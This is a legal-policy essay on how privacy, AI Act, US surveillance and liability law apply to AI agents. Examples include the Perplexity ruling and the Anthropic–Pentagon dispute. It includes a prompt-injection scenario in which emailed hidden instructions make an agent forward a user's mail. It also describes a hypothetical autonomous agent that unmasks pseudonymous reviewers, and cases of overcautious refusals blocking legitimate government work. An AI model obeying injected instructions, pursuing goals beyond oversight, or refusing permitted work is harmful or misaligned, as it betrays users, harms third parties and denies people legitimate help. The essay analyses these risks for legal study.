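Britain kept a near copy of the GDPR when it left the EU. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) published a report on agents in January 2026, and the first new risk it lists is the difficulty of determining who is controller and who is processor along the supply chain. The ICO still holds organisations responsible for any agent they develop, deploy or build into their systems. Lewis Silkin's *ICO tech futures report* (2026) quotes its statement that an agent's autonomy "does not mean the removal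 of human, and therefore organisational, responsibility". Inside Privacy's *ICO Shares Early Views on Agentic AI Data Protection* notes that the ICO expressly states the report is not guidance.

### Duties that are hard to apply

Purpose limitation is difficult because people want agents for open-ended tasks. The ICO warns that companies may accommodate this by defining their purposes too broadly. "Booking business travel" is a specific purpose, but almost any use of data would be compatible with "helping with whatever the user asks". A provider could treat each instruction as a separate purpose, but this stops working once the agent keeps information between tasks. It might record that a traveller dislikes early flights, and also that a colleague who wrote to him is having surgery. If it later helps him plan a project team, it may use the information about her surgery for a purpose she did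 not have in mind when she wrote. The AEPD says controllers must ask whether an agent's long-term memory needs to contain personal data from past cases at all.

Data minimisation depends mainly on the agent's instructions and what data it can access. In AEPD's example, an agent checking whether an employee is on the guest list for an event could download the whole list or ask the organiser about that one name. Minimisation is harder in a mailbox, because the agent may have to read several messages to find the one containing the dates of a conference. A human assistant might also have to read several, but would not send a copy of each to another company's servers.

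AEPD also recommends a rule of thumb from browser security, which it calls the rule of 2. An unsupervised agent may have at most two of three properties: it processes content that outsiders control, it can reach sensitive information, and it can act automatically. The trip-booking agent has all three, because anyone can email the traveller, the mailbox contains health data, and the agent can make payments. A stranger could therefore send a message with hidden instructions to forward the traveller's correspondence. Requiring the traveller to approve each purchase, as in the live test in Japan, protects his money, but the agent could still forward his emails.

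AEPD warns that an agent could also give consent or enter into a contract for its user by mistake, under attack, or because a website requires it for access. The airline may ask on its site for permission to share the traveller's data with advertisers, and the agent may click "accept" to reach the booking form. Consent under the GDPR must be an informed and unambiguous sign of the person's own wishes. A click the traveller never saw is doubtful evidence of those wishes, though the airline may be unable to tell who clicked.

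The colleague can ask the controller for access to her data, but she would have little reason to ask unless she suspected that an agent had read her message. In *Pankki S* (2023), a Finnish bank employee who was also a customer wanted to know who had looked at his records. The Court of Justice held that he could learn when and why staff had consulted them, but generally not their names. By that logic, the colleague can ask when and why the agent opened her message. AEPD adds that the logs also contain the instructions that started the agent, and that an access request could cover those too. Her request might then reveal what the traveller had typed, so the controller would have to weigh his privacy against hers.

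Explaining an agent's decisions is harder still. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a telephone company had refused a woman a contract after an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure actually applied to her data. AEPD notes that an agent may take a different route each time it gets the same request. The controller therefore needs a record made at the time, because nobody can rely on running the agent again to find out what it did.

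Article 22 of the GDPR protects people from decisions that a machine makes alone, if these have legal effects on them or affect them in a similarly significant way. Buying a ticket has a legal effect, since it binds the traveller to a contract. If he clearly authorised the purchase, the exception for explicit consent would probably apply. But the colleague authorised nothing. Suppose the agent reads that she will miss the conference and gives up her place in a group booking. The AEPD asks whether a decision could significantly affect someone's circumstances or choices, last a long time, or exclude them. Losing a hotel room may not be serious enough, but losing a place on a course she needs for promotion may be. If the decision does qualify, its use of health data means that the controller also needs her explicit consent or a public-interest basis in legislation, and the controller would have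 neither.

### How the AI Act classifies agents

The EU's AI Act (2024) regulates AI mainly as a product and does not define agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* describes agents as ordinary AI systems that typically contain a general-purpose model, so the existing rules for AI systems and general-purpose models apply. The Commission calls this view preliminary. Since August 2026, transparency rules have applied to agents that interact with people or generate content.

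Most of the Act's other duties apply only to high-risk systems, and *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) explains that an agent's risk classification depends on its use, not its architecture. Screening job applicants is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, but booking flights is not. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) reports that draft Commission guidelines from May would count a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider excludes high-risk uses in the instructions, contracts and terms of service. A customer who used the system to rank applicants despite such an exclusion could take on the provider's duties. The high-risk rules start to apply in December 2027 for the listed uses and in August 2028 for AI in products such as machinery.

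Hacker and Holweg (2026), in *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*, agree that agents are AI systems but want distinct obligations for them. They locate the new risks in the "orchestration layer", where software coordinates several agents and outside services, and think oversight should move there. For contracts, they propose a "traffic light" system that ties an agent's authority to the risk of the task, and a statutory list of legal acts that nobody may delegate to an agent. Under such a system, the traveller's agent might search for flights freely but need approval to buy a ticket. Consent to the release of medical records would be an obvious candidate for the list.

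Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026) are less confident in the Act. In *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*, they say legislators wrote it without agents in mind, and they see gaps in five areas, including privacy. The Act doesn't answer the colleague's question. It divides duties between the provider of a system and the deployer who uses it, and these roles don't match those in the GDPR. A company that rents out an AI travel agent may be a provider under the AI Act but only a processor under the GDPR.

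### Tools and their users in American law

American lawmakers have also begun to rule out autonomy as a defence. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in a civil suit that the system caused the alleged harm autonomously. Air Canada lost a case before a Canadian tribunal in 2024 after trying a version of this defence. Its website's chatbot had misinformed a passenger about bereavement fares, and the airline suggested, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

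AB 316 creates no new liability. Defendants can still argue that they did not cause the harm, that they could not have foreseen it, or that someone else was partly at fault. If the agent forwarded the colleague's message to the airline, the provider could not defend itself by saying that the agent acted on its own. But the provider could argue that the traveller was partly at fault for connecting the whole mailbox, and he could respond that the provider should have filtered what the agent sends.

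The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, had to choose between a user and a provider in *Amazon.com Services v. Perplexity AI*, decided on 4 August 2026. Perplexity makes Comet, a browser with an optional assistant that can shop for its user. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon had told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products were not authorised to use the store, and Perplexity had declined to label the assistant's traffic, which would have let Amazon block it. Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and a similar Californian law against hacking. In March, a district court granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that lasts until the case is decided. The district judge distinguished a user's consent from the platform's authorisation, according to JOLT Digest, a Harvard publication. On that view, a shopper could let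 the assistant into an account, but Amazon could still shut it out.

The appeal judges set the injunction aside on the different question of who had accessed Amazon's computers. According to *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026), Comet runs on the user's machine and loads Amazon's pages like any other browser. Its assistant takes screenshots, sends them to Perplexity's servers and gets navigation instructions back, but those servers never contact Amazon's. The statute punishes "whoever" gains access without authorisation, and "whoever" covers people and companies. The opinion calls the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The judges concluded that the user had accessed Amazon with the tool's help, and that Amazon was therefore unlikely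 to win against Perplexity. They were also concerned that Amazon's reading of the statute could expose ordinary users to criminal liability.

The holding is narrower than the phrase "a tool, not a person" suggests. The judges confined it to the meaning of "access" and the facts before them, and they left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort. Ropes & Gray warns that the outcome might differ for an agent that contacts a website directly from its provider's servers. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the same court held a company liable for continuing to enter Facebook with its users' permission after Facebook told it to stop. The judges distinguished that case but did not overrule it.

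So a user's permission is not always enough when a platform objects. Here it made Perplexity's liability for hacking unlikely, but the judges noted that Amazon can still forbid agents in its terms of service. A shopper who uses one anyway may be breaking a contract. In comments on McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now instead sue the users, who would be much less able than Perplexity to defend themselves. Amazon asked the court to reconsider, complaining that the ruling had "degraded website owners' ability to set the terms" for agents, according to MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court refused on 10 September.

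European data protection law would treat the same facts differently. Perplexity's servers did not access Amazon's, but they received screenshots of pages from customers' accounts, which may show home addresses and past purchases. Receiving such data counts as processing under the GDPR, whichever computer requested the page.

### Agents that obey the law themselves

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) doubt that holding people responsible will be enough. *Law-Following AI* proposes that developers design agents to refuse to break the law, even when a principal orders them to, and that the law impose duties directly on agents without giving them the rights of persons. The paper's concern is agents that serve as henchmen, loyal to the principal and indifferent to the law. The threat of punishment does little to restrain a principal who expects to escape detection, or a government with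 legal immunity. Earlier schemes for building law into software required programmers to translate statutes into code, whereas language models can read the statutes themselves.

Their main argument concerns high-stakes settings such as government, and core parts of constitutional and criminal law. The idea suits data protection law less well because much of that law consists of standards, such as "necessary" and "compatible", on which lawyers disagree. In Amazon's lawsuit, for example, an agent following the district court's reading of the anti-hacking statute in April would have refused to shop on Amazon, but by September the same statute would have given it no reason to refuse. An agent that refused whenever the law was unclear would be of little use for ordinary errands, while one that went ahead whenever it found a plausible legal argument would hardly be constrained. An agent could instead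 refuse to do what is clearly a crime and ask the traveller about doubtful cases, though he is seldom a lawyer.

In practice, the developer would often choose how an agent interprets the law. Amazon and Perplexity would have given their agents opposite readings of the same statute, each in line with its own business. A developer's reading would apply to all its users, and they would have no judge to appeal to when an agent refused a request. Governments could also press developers to adopt official readings or enforce repressive laws. For example, an agent in a country that bans certain meetings might refuse to book a train to one. Starting with basic criminal and constitutional rules reduces this danger in countries where those rules are decent.

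A modest version would still help protect privacy. An agent that asks before sending anyone's health data to a third party would have protected the colleague without having to settle what the GDPR means.

### An agent with no identifiable principal

Suppose an anonymous person downloads an open-weight model, gives it a cryptocurrency wallet and tells it to earn money. The agent rents a server, identifies pseudonymous reviewers and sells their names to the businesses they criticised. A year later, the person has lost interest, but the agent is still running and paying for its own server.

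In *Ninth Circuit Rules AI Agents Are 'Tools, Not Persons' Under CFAA*, Nair sees a liability gap for agents that act without a user's direction. The court's reasoning assumes a user. If a tool cannot access a computer in the legal sense, and nobody is directing it, it is hard to say who did. But somebody released this agent and gave it its goal. If the creator had told it to unmask reviewers, the creator would plainly be the controller under the GDPR and a suitable defendant under AB 316, though someone would still have to find them. The creator's responsibility is less certain if they told the agent only to earn money and it chose the method. Under the GDPR, the creator could deny having determined the purpose of the processing. In California, the creator could not use the agent's autonomy as a defense, but could still argue that nobody would have foreseen what it did.

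If the reviewers cannot find the creator, they have to look for someone they can reach. In *Russmedia* (2025), a comparable case before the Court of Justice, an unknown person had posted an advertisement on a Romanian marketplace, using a woman's photographs and telephone number and falsely claiming that she offered sexual services. The Court held that the marketplace's operator was itself a controller of the data in the advertisement. It found that the operator should have checked for sensitive data and verified the advertiser's identity before publication, and could not rely on the legal exemption for companies that merely host other people's content.

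A marketplace where the agent sold names might have similar duties, at least if the listings revealed sensitive facts. The company that rents the agent a server has a better defence, because it publishes nothing and may not know what the agent does. If someone notifies the company of illegal content and it leaves the content up, it risks liability, but the reviewers would first have to find out which server the agent uses. If the agent sells names privately, the reviewers may have to pursue the buyers. A restaurant that buys a critic's name is a controller for that name and cannot claim the household exemption.

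## Legal limits on governments that use AI for surveillance

A police force or an intelligence service could also buy names from such an agent or run its own. In the United States, the Fourth Amendment would be the main limit on doing this, and the Supreme Court extended its reach in June 2026. In Europe, the GDPR and the AI Act both exempt national security, so human rights law is the main constraint on intelligence services.

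### From bank records to phone locations

The Fourth Amendment limits government surveillance only if it involves a search or a seizure, however sensitive the information collected. Since *Katz v. United States* (1967), in which FBI agents had attached a listening device to a public telephone booth, courts have found a search wherever officials intrude on an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable. Police generally need a warrant for such a search. A judge or magistrate may issue one only on probable cause, meaning good reason to expect evidence of a crime, and the warrant must describe what the police may search.

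In *Miller* and *Smith*, the Supreme Court based the third-party doctrine on the idea that customers who reveal information to a company take the risk that the company will pass it on. Applying the doctrine to smartphones would have left most of people's daily movements unprotected.

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court declined to extend *Miller* and *Smith* to phone location records. Investigators looking into a series of shop robberies had obtained 127 days of records showing which masts Timothy Carpenter's phone had connected to, almost 13,000 location points, under a court order that required less than probable cause. Five of the nine justices held that obtaining the records was a search. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that such records give a detailed account of a person's life, cost the police almost nothing, and cover time before anybody suspected the person. He added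 that phone owners don't share their location in any ordinary sense, because a phone creates these records just by being switched on. Roberts called the decision narrow. It left *Miller* and *Smith* in place, did not address national security, and did not decide whether the police need a warrant for less than seven days of records.

### The robbery in *Chatrie*

In May 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. Witnesses saw him and cameras recorded him approaching from a nearby church while talking on a phone, according to Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy* (2026). The police could not identify him, so they obtained a geofence warrant, which starts from a place and a time instead of a suspect. The warrant directed Google to search data from Location History, an optional feature that recorded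 a phone's position to within about 20 metres every two minutes.

Google first gave the police data, without names, on 19 phones that had been within 150 metres of the credit union around the time of the robbery. The police chose nine, and Google provided two hours of movements for each, including those outside the original circle. The police then asked for three names, and one was Okello Chatrie's. He pleaded guilty but kept his right to appeal.

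On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that the police had conducted a search. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for five justices, and Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed only with the result. According to NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026), the government tried to distinguish *Carpenter* by arguing that two hours of data reveal far less than 127 days, and that Chatrie had chosen to switch the feature on. Kagan replied that even two hours can reveal deeply private activities, and that "[w]here the Fourth Amendment applies, it applies". On consent, she noted that Google's requests had not described in detail how much it would collect, and might warn that the phone would not work correctly without the feature. She wrote that people do not give up their rights "just by doing the ordinary things cellphone users do" (quoted in The Philadelphia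 Inquirer, 2026).

Gorsuch would have asked whether Location History was one of Chatrie's "papers" or "effects", the words the Fourth Amendment uses, and he thought it was, even though Google stored it. That approach would readily protect a mailbox that someone has given an AI assistant access to. It would protect a data broker's profile of someone less, because that person has never seen the profile and has little claim to own it.

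The Court did not decide whether the warrant was valid and sent that question back to the appeals court. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson would have decided it now. In her view, at least the second and third stages of the search were unlawful because no magistrate supervised the choice of phones. Chatrie may gain nothing, since courts usually admit evidence that police gathered in good faith under a warrant later found defective. Google has also moved location histories onto users' own phones, so the police cannot repeat this procedure. But many other apps still collect such data, and ZwillGen's *Supreme Court Holds Geofence Warrants Are Fourth Amendment Searches* (2026) concludes that a subpoena will no longer be enough to make a company hand it over.

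### Data that agencies buy or find in public

Google was compelled to hand over Chatrie's data, but many apps sell similar data to brokers, who sell it to anyone, including government agencies. Both sides of the argument over whether such purchases are searches can cite Kagan's opinion. She wrote that the police conducted a search when they "gained access" to the records, which an agency also does when it buys them. But she also wrote that police intrude on the user's privacy when they "demand the information", and a purchase doesn't involve a demand.

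Agencies argue that nobody can reasonably expect privacy in data that anyone can buy. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden in 2021 that it did not read *Carpenter* as requiring a warrant for commercial location data. Older cases also let the police use what a private person found independently and then handed over. But if a user has not truly shared her movements with an app, it is odd to say that she has shared them with a broker she has never heard of. ZwillGen notes that *Chatrie* leaves open what kind of consent makes location data "truly shared", and expects the issue to arise where companies rely on consent to make money from such data. The argument against warrantless purchases seems better, at least for precise location data, but no Supreme Court decision settles the question.

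Congress has considered closing the gap by statute. The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would have stopped agencies from buying from brokers any data that they would need a court order to compel a company to disclose. The House of Representatives passed the bill by 219 votes to 199 in April 2024, but the Senate never voted on it. Its supporters have since tied it to the renewal of Section 702, a foreign surveillance law.

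Public posts have even less protection. Courts have generally held that people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in what they publish publicly. An officer who reads a forum is therefore not conducting a search, and by the same logic, neither is an AI agent that reads every post on it. Pseudonymous writers conceal only their names, which may now take only a few dollars to uncover.

The First Amendment gives anonymous writers some protection. Officials may not punish people for criticising the government, and in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on anonymous campaign leaflets. But a writer who only fears that an agency has identified her will struggle to get a court to hear her case. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), the Court dismissed a challenge to the Army's monitoring of civilian protest. The Army had gathered its information largely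 from newspapers and public meetings, and the plaintiffs had shown only that the monitoring discouraged them from speaking, not that the Army had harmed them or was about to.

### When analysis itself might be a search

Governments also hold many records of their own, such as tax returns, logs of border crossings and photographs of licence plates. Once officials have obtained a record lawfully, they can generally look at it again without a new warrant. The Privacy Act of 1974 restricts how federal agencies share and match records, but it has broad exceptions. An AI system could combine all these records to work out who is ill, who is having an affair or who attends which political meetings, even though no single record contains the answer.

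Some judges and scholars argue that such aggregation is itself a search. A federal appeals court adopted this argument in 2010, after police had tracked a man's car for four weeks. Judge Douglas Ginsburg reasoned that anyone might have seen the man on a single trip, but nobody would have watched all of them, and the pattern revealed things that no single trip did. When the case reached the Supreme Court as *United States v. Jones*, the majority relied instead on the fact that police had physically attached a tracker to the car. In 2021 another appeals court applied similar reasoning to Ginsburg's in a case about Baltimore's police, who had used planes to photograph the whole city for hours each day. It held that the police conducted a search when they used the images to reconstruct people's movements, even though everything in the images had happened outdoors.

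If courts extended this reasoning to AI, a search would occur when a system infers the private fact, even if officials had lawfully obtained each record. *Carpenter* offers some support, because Roberts rejected the idea that police are not conducting a search if they have to infer the private fact from the data.

The legal scholar Orin Kerr has asked how courts would apply such a theory. They would have to decide how many records amount to a search, which tools the theory covers, and what evidence to exclude when police collected each item lawfully. Detectives also draw inferences when they study a large case file, and nobody suggests that they need a warrant for that.

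*Chatrie* helps the aggregation theory less than it might seem to, because Kagan treated location records as private from the first minute and so refused to ask whether the police had gone "too far". The theory needs a point at which records that are harmless separately become a search when combined. A court could avoid counting records by requiring a warrant when officials use automated analysis to learn something about a particular person that they would have needed a warrant to obtain directly. This rule would cover reconstructing someone's movements from licence plates and receipts, but not ordinary checks for tax fraud. It would depend on agencies keeping records of what they asked their systems.

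Justice Samuel Alito's dissent in *Chatrie* warns that Fourth Amendment protection will spread too far. According to Bomboy (2026), in *Justices say police access to geofence data falls under Fourth Amendment protection*, Alito thought that the ruling and *Carpenter* together protected "any sensitive personal information" that third parties collect and own. If he is right, *Miller* may no longer be good law. Fraud investigations would then become considerably harder, because investigators often need bank records to establish probable cause and could not show it before obtaining them.

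Kagan's opinion suggests a limit on what is protected. ZwillGen reports that she likened Location History to "emails, documents, photographs, or calendars", which users regard as their own even when a company stores them. A bank's ledger of a customer's payments is less obviously the customer's own. By that standard, the messages the trip-booking agent reads would be protected, but the card payment would not. Medical bills, search queries and chatbot conversations fall somewhere in between, and Alito is right that the majority did not say where protection ends.

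### The lapse of Section 702

The dispute over whether the government needs a separate warrant to search data it has already collected is furthest advanced in foreign intelligence. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act let agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad, with the help of American communications companies and without a court order for each target. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approved the procedures each year. The agencies also obtained messages Americans had sent to those foreigners, and the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) could search the collection for an American's name.

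Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April* explains that such a query may be a separate search under the Fourth Amendment. A federal appeals court lent support to this view in 2019, and a district judge adopted it in the same case in December 2024, but the surveillance court has rejected it. If the district judge is right, asking an AI system to look through the whole collection for suspicious Americans should require at least as much justification as querying one name.

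Congress twice postponed the expiry of Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) in the spring of 2026. The House passed a three-year renewal in April, but the Senate declined to take it up, according to The Washington Times (2026). Section 702 then lapsed on 12 June. In *FISA Section 702 almost certain to expire after House votes against extension*, the privacy campaign group EPIC blamed Republican leaders for refusing votes on reform. The office of the Senate Republican Leader (2026) blamed Democrats for blocking renewal and opposed "harmful new restrictions".

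Surveillance under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) continued after the section's repeal in June. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that orders already in force remain valid until they expire, and that the surveillance court had reportedly approved another year of collection in March. Companies must still obey existing directives, and the court can hold them in contempt if they refuse. Unless Congress revives the law, the government will generally need an individual order for each target after March 2027, with probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent. Two senior Republican senators have urged the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap.

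The bills before Congress differ mainly on when the government may search data collected under Section 702 for information about Americans. H.R. 8035 would renew Section 702 unchanged. S. 3893 would require a warrant for these searches and narrow the range of companies that must assist with surveillance. EPIC lists three reform bills, the Government Surveillance Reform Act, the SAFE Act and the Protect Liberty Act. Earlier versions of all three also restricted government purchases from data brokers. Restricting both searches and purchases makes sense because an agency that loses one source can otherwise turn to the other. The lapse of Section 702 does not affect data purchases or the government's analysis of messages it already holds.

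### Anthropic and the Defense Department

Anthropic and the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, were arguing about analysis while Congress debated collection. The department had used Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's model for national security work, since March 2025. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by January 2026 the terms allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare".

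In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept these two. On surveillance, it argued that AI enables things that "existing law was not written to address", and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic's request for relief from defence department's advance* reports that the department considered the limits unnecessary because laws and military policies already covered them. The department also objected to a supplier having any say over military operations. At a meeting between the two sides on 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but said other suppliers had never raised them.

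Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply the model without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could not do any business with it. Its formal designation as a supply chain risk followed in early March.

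Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two statutes. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair process. She also found that the company did not meet the older statute's definition of a supply chain risk, which concerns sabotage by "an adversary". By then the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic had secret access to deployed models. Lin accepted that the department could choose another supplier but ruled that it could not punish Anthropic. Axios expected the government to appeal (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

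The federal appeals court in Washington reached a different result under a 2018 procurement law, whose definition covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person". On 25 September it voted two to one to uphold Claude's exclusion from the department's supply chain. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority found "ample support" for the department's view of the risk. The majority also found no breach of the Constitution, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

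On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it. Neither lawsuit depended on whether mass surveillance with AI would be legal.

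### Whether a supplier's terms can stand in for law

The department says the law already prevents mass surveillance, but the law may not cover data that agencies buy. After *Chatrie*, the government generally needs a warrant to make companies hand over location records. An agency could instead buy the location records of millions of people, have a model write a profile of each person, and argue that no court had forbidden this. "All lawful uses" would then include the practice, but Anthropic's terms would not allow it.

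A contract is a weak safeguard, however. According to Judge Lin's order, Anthropic cannot enforce its limits technically and cannot directly see how the department uses the model. It would probably learn of a breach only from a leak or from the department itself. The people under surveillance are not parties to the contract, so they would have trouble suing under it. The department can also turn to other companies, and Canadian Lawyer reports that OpenAI and xAI had accepted its demands. If every company refused, an agency could still run an open-weight model on its own computers.

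Training a model to refuse certain requests might constrain its users more than a contract does, because the model can refuse even when the company doesn't know what those users are doing. But refusals can also obstruct legitimate work. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to help resolve the problem.

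It is also debatable whether a company should set such limits on an elected government. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that the military faces "operational uncertainty" if an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses. The concern is reasonable, because a company can change its terms when its owners or commercial interests change, and voters have no say in those terms. But a company that declines to provide a service is not making law. As a commentary in Lawfare argues, the government can end its relationship with a supplier without special powers.

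The appeals court's ruling makes such terms less likely in future contracts. CCIA, a technology trade association, warns in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain. After seeing Anthropic excluded, other suppliers may accept whatever clause they are offered. A supplier's terms can delay a particular use of a particular model, but they cannot replace a law. Congress could put a similar limit into a statute that applied whichever model an agency used, let inspectors see the logs and gave affected people a right to sue.

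### Security exemptions in Europe

European legislators have written more rules for AI but have largely exempted intelligence services from them. The GDPR excludes national security because the EU's founding treaty reserves it to each member state. A separate directive requires police to have a legal basis for processing personal data and allows them to use sensitive data only where strictly necessary.

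The national security exemption from EU law is narrower when a government needs a company's help. In *Privacy International* (2020), the EU's Court of Justice considered a British law that made telephone companies pass bulk data to the intelligence services. The court held that EU law applied because the companies were processing the data, even though the purpose was national security, and that EU law did not allow such general and indiscriminate transfers. By similar reasoning, a European data broker would need a legal ground under the GDPR to sell location histories to an intelligence service, even if the GDPR did not bind the buyer. If the service intercepts the data itself, without placing duties on a company, only national law and human rights treaties apply.

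The Court has also limited automated analysis. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), it allowed governments to make telecoms companies screen everyone's traffic and location data only when there is a serious present or foreseeable threat to national security. A person must check each match before anyone acts on it. In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), a case on airline passenger screening, it ruled out self-learning systems that could change their own assessment criteria without human review.

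The AI Act exempts systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the operator is public or private. If a company sells the same system to intelligence services and police forces, it must comply with the Act for police use, while the intelligence services' own use stays exempt. The Act also bars police, with narrow exceptions, from using real-time facial recognition in public places, and bars anyone from building face-recognition databases by indiscriminately copying images from the internet. Its list of prohibited practices does not specifically forbid police from identifying anonymous posters in bulk.

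The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in 2024. The convention does not cover national defence, and states need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests. Those activities must still respect democratic institutions and comply with international human rights law. That law includes the European Convention on Human Rights, an older treaty that binds all 46 members of the Council of Europe and has no general exemption for national security.

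Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life. A state may interfere with it for national security, but only under accessible and foreseeable law, and only as far as is necessary in a democratic society. In *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that states may intercept communications in bulk, but required independent authorisation at the outset, supervision during the operation, and a review afterwards. The court found that Britain had violated Article 8, partly because a minister rather than an independent body had authorised the interception.

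The European Court of Human Rights also accepts a version of the aggregation argument. In *Rotaru v. Romania* (2000), it held that even public information can be part of someone's private life when the authorities systematically collect and store it. In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), Moscow police had found images of a man's solitary protest on a public Telegram channel and used face recognition to identify him and then to arrest him in the metro. The court held that this use of face recognition violated Article 8, which protects private life.

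Germany's Constitutional Court has come closest to deciding how the law should treat AI analysis of existing files. In 2023 it struck down rules in Hesse and Hamburg that let the police link their databases and analyse them automatically. It held that such analysis can interfere with people's rights beyond the original collection of the data, because it can produce new knowledge about them, and that more powerful methods require stricter conditions. American courts have not yet adopted that principle for records the government lawfully holds.

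People who suspect secret surveillance can also bring a case more easily in Europe than in the United States. The European Court of Human Rights often lets them challenge a surveillance law without proving that anyone monitored them, if they have no effective remedy at home. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the US Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to Section 702 because the plaintiffs could not show that interception of their messages was "certainly impending". The European procedure is slow, however. The final judgment in *Big Brother Watch* came nearly eight years after the first application in 2013, and an agency could replace its AI systems many times in that period.

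## Fines, lawsuits and other sanctions after a violation

Intelligence services may be exempt from privacy law, but the companies that sell them tools usually are not, and neither are private individuals who publish what they find. The law relies mostly on the threat of a penalty after a violation, because it cannot physically stop a company from copying photographs or an agent from reading a mailbox.

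### What makes a penalty effective

Somebody has to notice the violation and find out who committed it. A court or regulator needs jurisdiction over that person or company, which must own enough to pay, and the penalty has to be larger than the gain. The economist Gary Becker argued in 1968 that offenders weigh a penalty by their chance of incurring it. On that reasoning, a violation does not pay if

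$$d \cdot i \cdot j \cdot \min(F, A) > G$$

Here $d$ is the chance that someone detects the violation, $i$ the chance that investigators then identify the violator, and $j$ the chance that a court or regulator has jurisdiction and imposes the penalty. $F$ is the penalty, $A$ the assets the penalty can reach, and $G$ the gain. Suppose a data broker earns $1 million by selling the names of anonymous writers. If $d$ is 20% and $i$ and $j$ are each 50%, the broker has a 5% chance of paying, so the penalty must exceed $20 million to deter it. If the broker owns only $2 million, no fine can deter it. For accidents, $G$ is the money a company saves by taking fewer precautions.

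Fines under the GDPR can reach €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. That is a serious threat to a company with a large business in Europe. In 2023, Ireland's regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion for sending Europeans' data to the United States, and Meta could not ignore the fine because it runs its European business from Dublin.

An order to delete data or models takes away what the violator gained, so the regulator doesn't have to work out the right size for a fine. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Everalbum, a photo storage company, to delete face recognition models it had built with customers' pictures. Everalbum paid no fine. In 2023 the commission required the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to delete models from a system that had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. The joint board of European regulators said in December 2024 that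 its members may also order a developer to erase a model trained on unlawful data, if the order is proportionate.

Orders to delete a model work best when one company has the only copy. An inspector can confirm that a file is gone from a server but not that nobody copied it first, and a developer cannot recall an open-weight model from the people who have downloaded it. Regulators will also hesitate to destroy a model that millions of people use if only a small part of its training data was unlawful.

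An injunction orders a defendant to do something or stop doing it, and a judge can punish disobedience as contempt of court. It suits deliberate conduct, such as selling a database, but a company that cannot fully control its agents may have to switch them off to guarantee compliance.

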